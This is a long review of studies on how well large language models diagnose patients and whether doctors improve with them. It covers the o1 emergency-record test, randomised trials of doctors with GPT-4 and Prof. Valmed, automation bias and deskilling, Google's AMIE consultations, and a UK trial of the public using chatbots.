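Two other attending internists, both members of the research team, had read each complete record, including later visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing who had written them. Software hid the source by reducing each list to disease names and spelling out abbreviations. An emergency physician checked 100 of the converted lists and found one error. The graders usually could not identify the source; one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

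A list counted as correct if it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close to it. The paper's text gives the percentages below without confidence intervals, so the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals calculated with Wilson's formula for 76 patients.

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (56–77) | 55.3% (44–66) | 50.0% (39–61) |
| End of emergency visit | 72.4% (61–81) | 61.8% (51–72) | 52.6% (42–63) |
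| Admission | 81.6% (71–89) | 78.9% (69–87) | 69.7% (59–79) |

The doctors and the model all read the same patients' records, so the differences between them can be significant even though the ranges overlap. An analysis that accounted for the shared records found significant differences at the first two points and none at admission. At triage, o1 got 51 of the 76 patients right, against 42 and 38 for the doctors.

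Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs, improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model identified a history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and correctly proposed lupus as the cause.

Like Microsoft's emergency set, these records are better evidence than published cases, because the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. But the sample is small and comes from one academic hospital. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyse which patients the model got wrong, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.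 Everyone in the sample was ill enough for a hospital bed, so the result, like Microsoft's, is weak evidence about patients whom doctors send home.

### Was the gap widest when information was scarcest?

Brodeur and colleagues write that o1's advantage was greatest at triage, when the least is known about the patient. Their figures only partly support this. Doctor 1 trailed o1 by 12 percentage points at triage, 11 at the end of the emergency visit and 3 at admission. Doctor 2 trailed by 17, 20 and 12 points, so that gap was widest at the end of the emergency visit. For both doctors, the gap was smallest at admission.

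There are two plausible reasons, and the study can't separate them. One is that later records are more likely to contain the answer. By admission, the record includes a ward team's written assessment, and a reader can adopt the team's diagnosis. At triage there is little to copy, so a reader has to think of diseases that could fit a complaint and a few measurements. An LLM has read very widely, which should help most at this stage.

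The choice of doctors is the other reason the internists fell behind o1 at triage and caught up at admission. Kristen Panthagani, a physician completing her emergency medicine residency, argues in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* on You Can Know Things that internists rarely work at triage but often admit patients.

The model's accuracy was lowest at triage, where it had little information and missed a third of the diagnoses. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which tested 21 LLMs on 29 vignettes, found a similar pattern. The models were consistently weakest at listing possible diseases and choosing tests, and generally stronger at naming the final diagnosis.

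### A 2024 model in a 2026 journal

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. By the time the paper appeared, the company had replaced both, first with o3 and then with the GPT-5 models. The researchers expect newer models to do as well or better. For average diagnostic accuracy that is reasonable, since o1-preview did much better than GPT-4 on the journal cases. The emergency result is best read as an estimate of what LLMs could already do in late 2024.

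On the teaching cases, the researchers also counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider straight away. The median share that o1-preview listed was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the share for GPT-4, the fully trained doctors or the trainees. Progress on the average case did not clearly bring progress on these diagnoses, so a hospital would need to test the safety of whichever current model it meant to use.

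### The objection that doctors competed on the machine's ground

The most common criticism is that both sides worked only from text. A doctor in an emergency department sees how ill someone looks, examines them and asks questions. The two doctors in the study could do none of this, whereas the format did not restrict the LLM, which works from text. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that emergency medicine is not "a diagnostic puzzle on text-based patient descriptions", and said the tests leave out resuscitation and talking to frightened families, among other things.

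Panthagani adds that the model read the results of the emergency team's interviews, examinations and chosen tests. The study also did not compare the model with that team, because it did not score the team's first diagnoses.

The researchers concede most of this. Their paper states that it tested only text-based performance, that clinicians routinely rely on what they see and hear, such as signs of a patient's distress, and that existing studies suggest AI models reason less well about such inputs. Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the models are good at combining information a physician has gathered, but "not at all good" at the other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient or hearing the hesitation in their voice. He claims only that the study shows the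 high scores on vignettes were not just an artefact of vignettes, because they held up on real clinical data. He sees the model as a second set of eyes that could warn doctors when they may be going in the wrong direction.

The objection is decisive against headlines about AI beating emergency doctors, but much weaker against Rodman's claim, since a colleague who gives a second opinion from the notes has the same limits as the two doctors in the study. But Rodman also told Michigan Public that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

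Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, partly address the complaint that no emergency doctors took part in the o1 study. In Hangzhou, China, they gave the records of 154 emergency patients to five LLMs and divided the same records among 15 emergency doctors with three to five years' experience. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, got the main diagnosis fully right in 83% of cases, against 62% for the doctors. But the doctors were junior, and the study does not show whether models or doctors would do better at triage, because the records included examination findings, test results and imaging.

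Panthagani's other objection is harder to answer because it concerns what the researchers measured. It also applies to SDBench. An emergency doctor who can list only five possible causes of chest pain will include a rare but deadly one ahead of heartburn. If the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list is scored as wrong even though the doctor did the right thing. Panthagani would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions. The closest measure in the paper is the count of cannot-miss diagnoses, on which o1-preview had no clear lead. Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next.

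### Diagnosis and management can come apart

Choosing what to do for a patient, which doctors call management, is a separate skill from diagnosis. GPT-4 earned 92% of the points on the six diagnostic cases and 42% on the five management cases. Doctors with their usual references scored 74% and 34%. The two sets had different marking schemes, so the drop only suggests that GPT-4 is worse at management. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a separate experiment with a similar gap, in which chatbots given complete written scenarios identified 95% of the conditions but recommended the right management in only 56% of scenarios.

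In *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good at Diagnosing Health Problems*, Andrew Parsons, a doctor and medical educator at the University of Virginia, distinguishes diagnosis from management. He describes diagnosis as largely a matter of matching a patient to a known pattern, usually with one right answer, whereas management means choosing among several reasonable options for a particular person. He imagines two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer for whom different plans make sense. One is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment despite the risk of incontinence. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him far more than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring.

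Parsons concludes that doctors remain better at such choices, but he offers no test of this, and the model did better in the *Science* test. On the management cases, o1-preview scored 89%, about 48 percentage points above doctors with their usual references. The large gap between diagnosis and management seen in GPT-4 had nearly closed. However, a panel of experts had agreed in advance which answers deserved points, so the marking scheme could not reward knowing that a particular patient would be miserable waiting. There were also only five cases. The results are good evidence that a model can set out sensible next steps on paper, but weak evidence that patients would be better off following them.

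The researchers call for prospective trials and want hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. Brodeur said in DHI's *AI vs. physicians* (2026) that the next step is to give physicians the models and test whether they make better decisions with them than with conventional resources. Such a trial would also have to count the extra tests that doctors order on the model's advice.

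## Randomised trials of doctors using AI to diagnose

Since 2023, several research teams have run the kind of trial Brodeur proposed, in which some doctors get a model and others have only conventional resources. These trials test whether doctors with an accurate system become as accurate as the system. In most of the trials they have not, even though a doctor could always copy the system's answer. Nearly all the trials used vignettes or simulated patients.

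### GPT-4 alongside the usual resources

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 US doctors recruited in late 2023, about half of them still in training and nearly all in internal medicine. All could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases.

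The trial used six unpublished diagnostic cases that o1-preview later attempted, and o1-preview's scores were compared with the trial's scores for doctors and GPT-4. For each case, the doctors filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had access to GPT-4 scored every part.

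The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The doctors with GPT-4 were not significantly faster either. When a researcher gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, its median score was 92%.

The doctors did use the tool, as all 22 surviving transcripts show. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors' prompts were the problem. To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers had refined a detailed prompt that included the whole case and all the questions. The doctors had no training, and only 8 of the 50 used an LLM every week. A doctor who types in one narrow question at a time may never see the answer that the full prompt produces.

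The scoring probably widened the gap as well. Much of the grid gives points for writing out evidence for and against each diagnosis, which an LLM does quickly and thoroughly. Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of getting the final diagnosis at least partly right compared with doctors without it (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). That could be a real benefit that the trial was too small to confirm. Goh and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so their result makes a large gain unlikely but leaves open whether there is a small one.

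### An opinion before or after the doctor's own

Some of the same researchers then tested whether a better-designed tool would help more. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases, scoring and model, GPT-4, but gave the model instructions for a structured discussion. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the program then showed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor could question the model before settling on an answer.

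The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to two groups. In one, 27 doctors saw the model's assessment before giving their own. The other 43 gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the model's. Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the model's assessment before answering and 82% when they saw it after, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The paper gives the model's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither group scored significantly lower than the model.

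The 75% comes from the second group's answers before they consulted the AI. That group's gain of 6.8 points is therefore the difference between the same doctors' first and revised answers, and a second look at a case can help even without AI. The AI-first group's gain of 9.9 points (interval 4.7 to 15) is sounder evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups of doctors.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool's design, because GPT-4 alone and doctors working without AI each scored about the same as in the earlier trial. But about 39% of the doctors used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial, so practice may also explain part of it.

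The two orders differed by only 3 points overall, which was not statistically significant. But doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care.

When the AI goes first, the doctor may not think far beyond its diagnosis. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to the first answer anchoring. The researchers found that the model also anchored on the doctor's answers. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently, but in the second-opinion group it received the doctor's answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and in 3% when the AI did.

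An AI's second opinion is less useful if it just repeats the doctor's, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. A developer could avoid this by having the model finish its own analysis before it sees the doctor's answers.

In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 12. The scores do not measure how serious a mistake would have been for a patient.

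### A certified system that saved time

GPT-4 was a general-purpose model that no regulator had certified for diagnosis. Prof. Valmed is an LLM system built for doctors, with safeguards against invented answers. It received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, so its maker can sell it there for medical use.

In the ALLIANCE trial, Johannes Knitza of Philipps University Marburg and his colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway to diagnose three cases with or without an AI system (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, 2026). The diseases were Cogan syndrome, which inflames the eyes and inner ears; dermatomyositis, which affects the muscles and skin; and familial Mediterranean fever.

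The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it. When they could name three diagnoses, their lists included the right one in 49.2% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 39.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors using the system took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the others.

Working alone, Prof. Valmed also had the right leading diagnosis in 33.3% of cases. Doctors using the system did become as accurate as it was in this trial, but it was no more accurate than doctors working in their usual way, so the trial is not a fair test of whether doctors can benefit from an AI system that outperforms them. It is also a narrow test of the product, because the cases came from published reports of three rare diseases and only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

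The doctors' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Before consulting the system, doctors in the AI group were on average 39% confident in their diagnoses and right 22% of the time. Afterwards they were 57% confident and right 33% of the time, widening the gap from 17 points to 24. A doctor who is too sure of a diagnosis may stop looking for another, which makes the time saved less valuable. The investigators also found signs that doctors relied on the system too much, but they rarely relied on it too little.

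### The form of the explanation

An LLM can give a bare answer, list alternatives or set out its reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether this choice matters. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to one of four groups. One group had no AI support, while the others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output:

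- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification;
- a step-by-step account of the reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

The group with step-by-step reasoning was right 12.2 percentage points more often than radiologists who had no AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains were 5.0 points with the single diagnosis and 2.5 points with the list, neither statistically significant.

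Spitzer and colleagues argue that visible reasoning lets radiologists check whether the advice is sound before accepting or rejecting it. The radiologists' answers partly support this. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was wrong too. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes people feel that it already covers every possibility.

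However, radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation followed wrong advice just as rarely as those who saw step-by-step reasoning, in 25% to 31% of cases. Those who saw the reasoning tended to accept correct advice slightly more often.

Part of the 12-point gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a single answer, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first diagnosis. In the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, radiologists with the list scored 96% and those with the reasoning scored 94%. But this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the correctness of the advice still favoured reasoning, so the format probably does matter too.

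*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at West China Hospital in Chengdu in which 28 doctors each diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease in three steps. The doctors first worked alone, then saw a list of ten diagnoses from o1, and finally saw the model's reasoning. Less experienced doctors and those from other specialties improved after seeing the list and no longer differed significantly from the blood specialists, who did not improve significantly. Adding the reasoning made no significant difference for any group.

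The two studies may disagree because the doctors saw the reasoning at different points. The radiologists saw it instead of a list, while the doctors in Chengdu saw it after reading a list and committing to an answer, when they may already have been anchored.

### The average gain

The studies differ so much that an average helps put any one of them in perspective. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies covering 498 doctors and found an effect of 0.20. In an update covering 42 studies published up to June 2026, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), the pooled effect was 0.22, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.27.

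The figure is Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

*g* ≈ (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation,

with a small correction for studies that have few participants. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.22 means that the average doctor with an LLM does better than about 59% of doctors without one.

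The pooled effect makes the 2024 GPT-4 trial look less negative. When planning it, Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the pooled *g* of 0.22 would be a gain of about 3.6 points, well inside their confidence interval of −4 to 8. A trial needs roughly 650 independent results to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and theirs had 244 completed cases from only 50 doctors.

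The effect varies widely with the specialty and the model. Most of the 42 studies were preprints or simulations, so the average is not an estimate of the gain in a working clinic.

Gains can be much larger when doctors have low accuracy on their own and the model performs far better. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 rare diseases, then diagnosed the same cases again on the same day after seeing an LLM's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of a second attempt.

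In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient played by an LLM. In randomly selected consultations, a second AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. The correct diagnosis was among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the system took about 11% longer, whereas Prof. Valmed saved time.

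The cases were deliberately difficult, and the researchers did not let the doctors look anything up, so the gain is larger than it would be for doctors who can consult their usual references. One of the researchers works for the system's maker.

| Study | Measure | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Marking scheme | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | Marking scheme | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
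| Everett and colleagues, AI second | Marking scheme | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Prof. Valmed trial | Leading diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Li and colleagues, mid-career (not randomised) | Leading diagnosis correct | 42% | 69% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, senior (not randomised) | Leading diagnosis correct | 59% | 83% | 90% |

None of these groups of doctors did better than the AI alone, though in principle they could have. Suppose a doctor is right on 60% of cases, a model is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least one of them is right on 96% of cases, so a doctor who always knew which answer to trust would outperform the model, but doctors find it hard to know when to trust the model's advice.

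The mid-career doctors in the orthopaedic study scored 69%, so they must often have rejected correct diagnoses. This also happens in routine care, where radiologists reading mammograms have overruled correct AI findings and clinicians in Kenya have ignored alerts from an AI tool.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice through automation bias, which can severely reduce their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

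When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right on only 19.8%, moderately experienced ones on 24.8%, and the most experienced on 45.5%. The researchers had built up the radiologists' trust in the AI before showing them wrong suggestions, so the figures show how far radiologists can be misled, not how often this happens in practice.

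*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation using text descriptions of breast scans, also found that more advanced trainees were much less likely to be misled. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to AI more when its answer is hard to check. This may be one reason that non-specialists, who have the most to gain from good advice, are also more likely to accept bad advice.

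LLMs could make the problem worse because their mistakes come in fluent, confident prose. To test this, researchers gave 44 doctors six invented cases and the option of consulting ChatGPT. One group saw sound recommendations, and the other saw recommendations with serious errors that the researchers had inserted. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT and that the doctors with flawed recommendations scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to use the tool.

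A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system with 72 doctors who had AI training. They worked on six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a score and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three LLMs from different model families rated the recommendations to produce the scores. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

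The result is encouraging but probably overstates the method's benefit. Half the recommendations were wrong, so the warnings had far more mistakes to catch than they would with a good model. Other LLMs may also spot errors planted by researchers more easily than errors an LLM makes itself, since models trained on similar text may share misconceptions.

Studies like these can easily overstate automation bias, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it unaided. Cusacovich and colleagues allowed for this by also running their system in the background during consultations where doctors couldn't see it. When the system's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of doctors' leading diagnoses matched it when they could see it, compared with 38.8% when they could not. Doctors would therefore probably have made most of these errors without the AI. The 17-point difference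 suggests some automation bias, but it was not statistically significant.

### Loss of skill

An hour-long trial can't show how working with AI for months affects doctors. They may practise their skills less, or look less carefully because they expect the AI to flag what they miss. The best-known evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen.

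*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

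They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If doctors this experienced lost skill within three months, trainees might be at greater risk.

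But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed at the same time. The four centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have examined each patient less thoroughly. The patients may also have differed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

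The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. If the only change had been that doctors became worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have matched or exceeded the earlier one. They may have become worse even with the software's help, but a heavier workload or a change in the patients could also explain the lower rate.

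Even if the doctors found less because of AI, they may not have lost ability. An endoscopist used to on-screen prompts could look less actively on a day without them and recover the habit within weeks. A stronger study would randomly assign the doctors, instead of the dates, to work with or without AI for a long period, then compare both groups on colonoscopies done without AI.

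## AI that interviews patients: Google's AMIE and tests with the public

Most of the trials with doctors used written cases, in which someone had already summarized the patient's illness. A system that interviews patients has to gather the facts itself, from people who may not know which ones matter. Google has built a research system to do this, called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), and has tested it with actors and then with patients at a Boston clinic. Members of the public already describe their symptoms to general-purpose chatbots, with much less encouraging results.

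### Training by self-play

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of AMIE. The researchers took PaLM 2, an older general-purpose Google LLM, and trained it further on medical exam questions, summaries of hospital notes and transcripts of about 89,000 real consultations in the US. Real transcripts cover a limited range of diseases and are full of slang, interruptions and references that only the people in the room understood, so the researchers also had the model hold practice consultations with itself, a method called self-play.

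For each disease, the system searched the web for passages on symptoms, treatment and the people who get it, and AMIE used them to write a description of a fictional patient. AMIE then played every part in the consultation. The patient answered truthfully from the description, the doctor started with no information, and a moderator decided when the conversation was over. A critic that knew the diagnosis then commented on the doctor's performance. The doctor used the criticism to redo the consultation with the same patient from the start, then repeated this once more.

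The preprint *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) includes the instructions, which are quite short. The doctor had to be empathetic and ask no more than two questions at a time. The critic had to check, among other things, that the doctor had asked enough to identify at least two likely diagnoses.

Each round of self-play produced 11,686 consultations covering 5,230 conditions. The researchers discarded those in which AMIE had missed the diagnosis, trained the model on the rest, and used the improved model for the next round. This method teaches AMIE only what the critic can recognise, and the simulated patients did not represent the full range of real patients. In simulated tests, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy.

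In a live consultation, AMIE takes three steps before each reply. It first summarises what the patient has said, lists possible diagnoses, notes missing information and judges how urgent the case is. It then drafts a reply, which usually asks further questions but may advise immediate action, such as a visit to the emergency room. Finally, it checks the draft for factual errors, repetition and lack of empathy.

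### Consultations with actors

The 2025 trial, published in *Nature*, followed the format of a standard medical school examination in which actors play patients. Tu and colleagues used 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK. An actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. The actors were not told whether they were chatting with AMIE or a doctor. Specialists, who were not told either, then graded the conversations and the lists of diagnoses.

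AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the doctors' at every length from one diagnosis to ten. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors playing patients rated it higher on 25 of 26, including empathy. AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly in how often they made things up.

The researchers also had AMIE list possible diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. These lists were about as accurate as those from AMIE's own conversations, and both were more accurate than the doctors' lists. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from the actors, and its advantage came from interpreting that information. An automated grader scored this comparison, though its scores closely matched the specialists'.

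The text-chat format favoured AMIE. Doctors are used to talking to patients in person, by telephone or by video, but here they could not see or hear them and had only two practice sessions. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which Tu and colleagues suggest may have made it seem to take more time and care. Much of primary care consists of ruling disease out, but only ten scenarios were designed mainly to describe people with no worrying new diagnosis.

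*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later trial, removed part of this handicap by giving AMIE a voice and access to the patient's camera. Careful reasoning takes too long for spoken conversation, so three components work at once. One talks to the patient, another keeps track of possible diagnoses and questions still to ask, and a third records what it sees and hears, such as a cough.

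Ten US primary care doctors and AMIE held video consultations on the same 100 scenarios. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of them and the doctors' in 77%. With three diagnoses allowed, the scores were 98% and 90%, which was not a significant difference. AMIE's first diagnosis was thus still more accurate in a format that doctors know well. However, the doctors could see the patient but had to keep their own cameras off.

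The widest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE earned 74% of the points and the doctors 47%. The doctors tended to ask questions instead of guiding patients through an examination on camera, perhaps because they normally examine people in person. But in one consultation, AMIE did not notice that the actor had moved the left knee instead of the right. In separate automated tests, it scored 3% on detecting rapid involuntary eye movements and 24% on tremor. Its diagnoses by video were about as accurate as those of a text-only version, so the camera helped with the examination more than with the diagnosis.

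### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients, who, unlike actors, have no script and may be worried about their health. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital whose records Brodeur had used to test o1. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

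This version of AMIE had not gone through the self-play training. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with detailed instructions that took it through five phases: introductions, history-taking, checking its theories, presenting possible diagnoses and answering final questions. After 50 patients, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

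The patients had booked an urgent care appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Participants had to speak English as their main language and have a laptop or desktop computer. Of 114 people who started, 100 completed a text chat with AMIE, up to five days before their appointment. Most of the others had technical problems.

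A doctor supervised every chat live through screen sharing and had to step in if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the conversation distressed the patient, if the AI's advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat, but supervisors spoke to patients during chats on three occasions, once to ask further questions to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. After every chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and could correct any errors.

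The clinic then sent the transcript, a summary and AMIE's possible diagnoses to the clinician who would see the patient. The clinicians were mostly doctors, many still in training, with a few nurse practitioners. Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis.

### How AMIE's diagnoses compared

Eight weeks after each appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis or something very close to it in 88 of the 98 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and first in 56%.

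The reference standard was weaker for some patients than for others. A test such as a scan or a laboratory result confirmed the diagnosis in 46 cases. The other 52 diagnoses rested on clinical judgement, often because a minor illness had cleared up by itself. The clinicians making those judgements may already have read AMIE's suggestions, which could have influenced the diagnoses later used to score it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in this group, though not significantly. The difference could reflect that influence, or minor illnesses may be easier to diagnose, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

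To compare AMIE with the clinicians, the researchers had a panel of internists grade both sides' diagnoses and management plans without knowing the source. They cut the two lists for each patient to the same length and put the plans into a common format. The graders found:

| What the panel graded | Result |
|---|---|
| Quality of the list of diagnoses | No significant difference |
| Appropriateness of the plan | No significant difference |
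| Safety of the plan | No significant difference |
| Practicality of the plan | Clinicians better |
| Cost-effectiveness of the plan | Clinicians better |

The clinicians could examine the patient, read the medical record and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues think this is why AMIE kept more possibilities open and suggested tests that were less practical. That is plausible, but o1 also tended to suggest unnecessary tests, so more information may not solve the problem. The researchers also set no margin for non-inferiority, and their sample of 98 may have been too small to detect a modest gap.

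### What a single group cannot show

Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so there was no comparison group that had appointments in the usual way. The study cannot show whether AMIE led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or fewer tests.

Clinicians completed surveys for 60 appointments and had been able to read AMIE's material in 44 of them. They found it helpful in 75% of those 44 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they said patients arrived better prepared. These results are useful for planning a trial, but they don't show whether the changes made appointments better or worse.

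Patients' attitudes to AI also improved after the chat, but the patients had known that a doctor was watching, had a friendly talk with a doctor afterwards, and received $25 to $50 for taking part. Fewer than half were confident that the system was honest or would keep their information confidential, and they trusted it less than actors had in earlier tests.

The study's small size also limits its safety result, because even if nothing goes wrong in 100 conversations, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had already sent emergencies elsewhere, so the study did not test whether AMIE would recognise one. The participants were a small part of the clinic's patients, and about half of the participants were under 50, while most people who came for urgent care were over 60.

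AMIE also could not act on its conclusions, unlike the systems in Utah's prescribing pilots. Tests so far show that a closely supervised AI can interview willing patients and produce a sensible list for their doctor. A randomised trial would be needed to show whether this improves their care.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms do so without medical supervision or an appointment. To study this, Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed, according to Reuters (2026). Each participant read one and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group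 could use any source they liked, such as a web search.

heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* gives the main numbers. They show how the answer was lost between the model and the person:

| Stage | Share naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| LLM given the scenario directly | 94.9% |
| LLM during the chat with a participant | 65–73% |
| Participant's answer after using an LLM | At most 34.5% |
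| Participant's answer in the control group | 47% |

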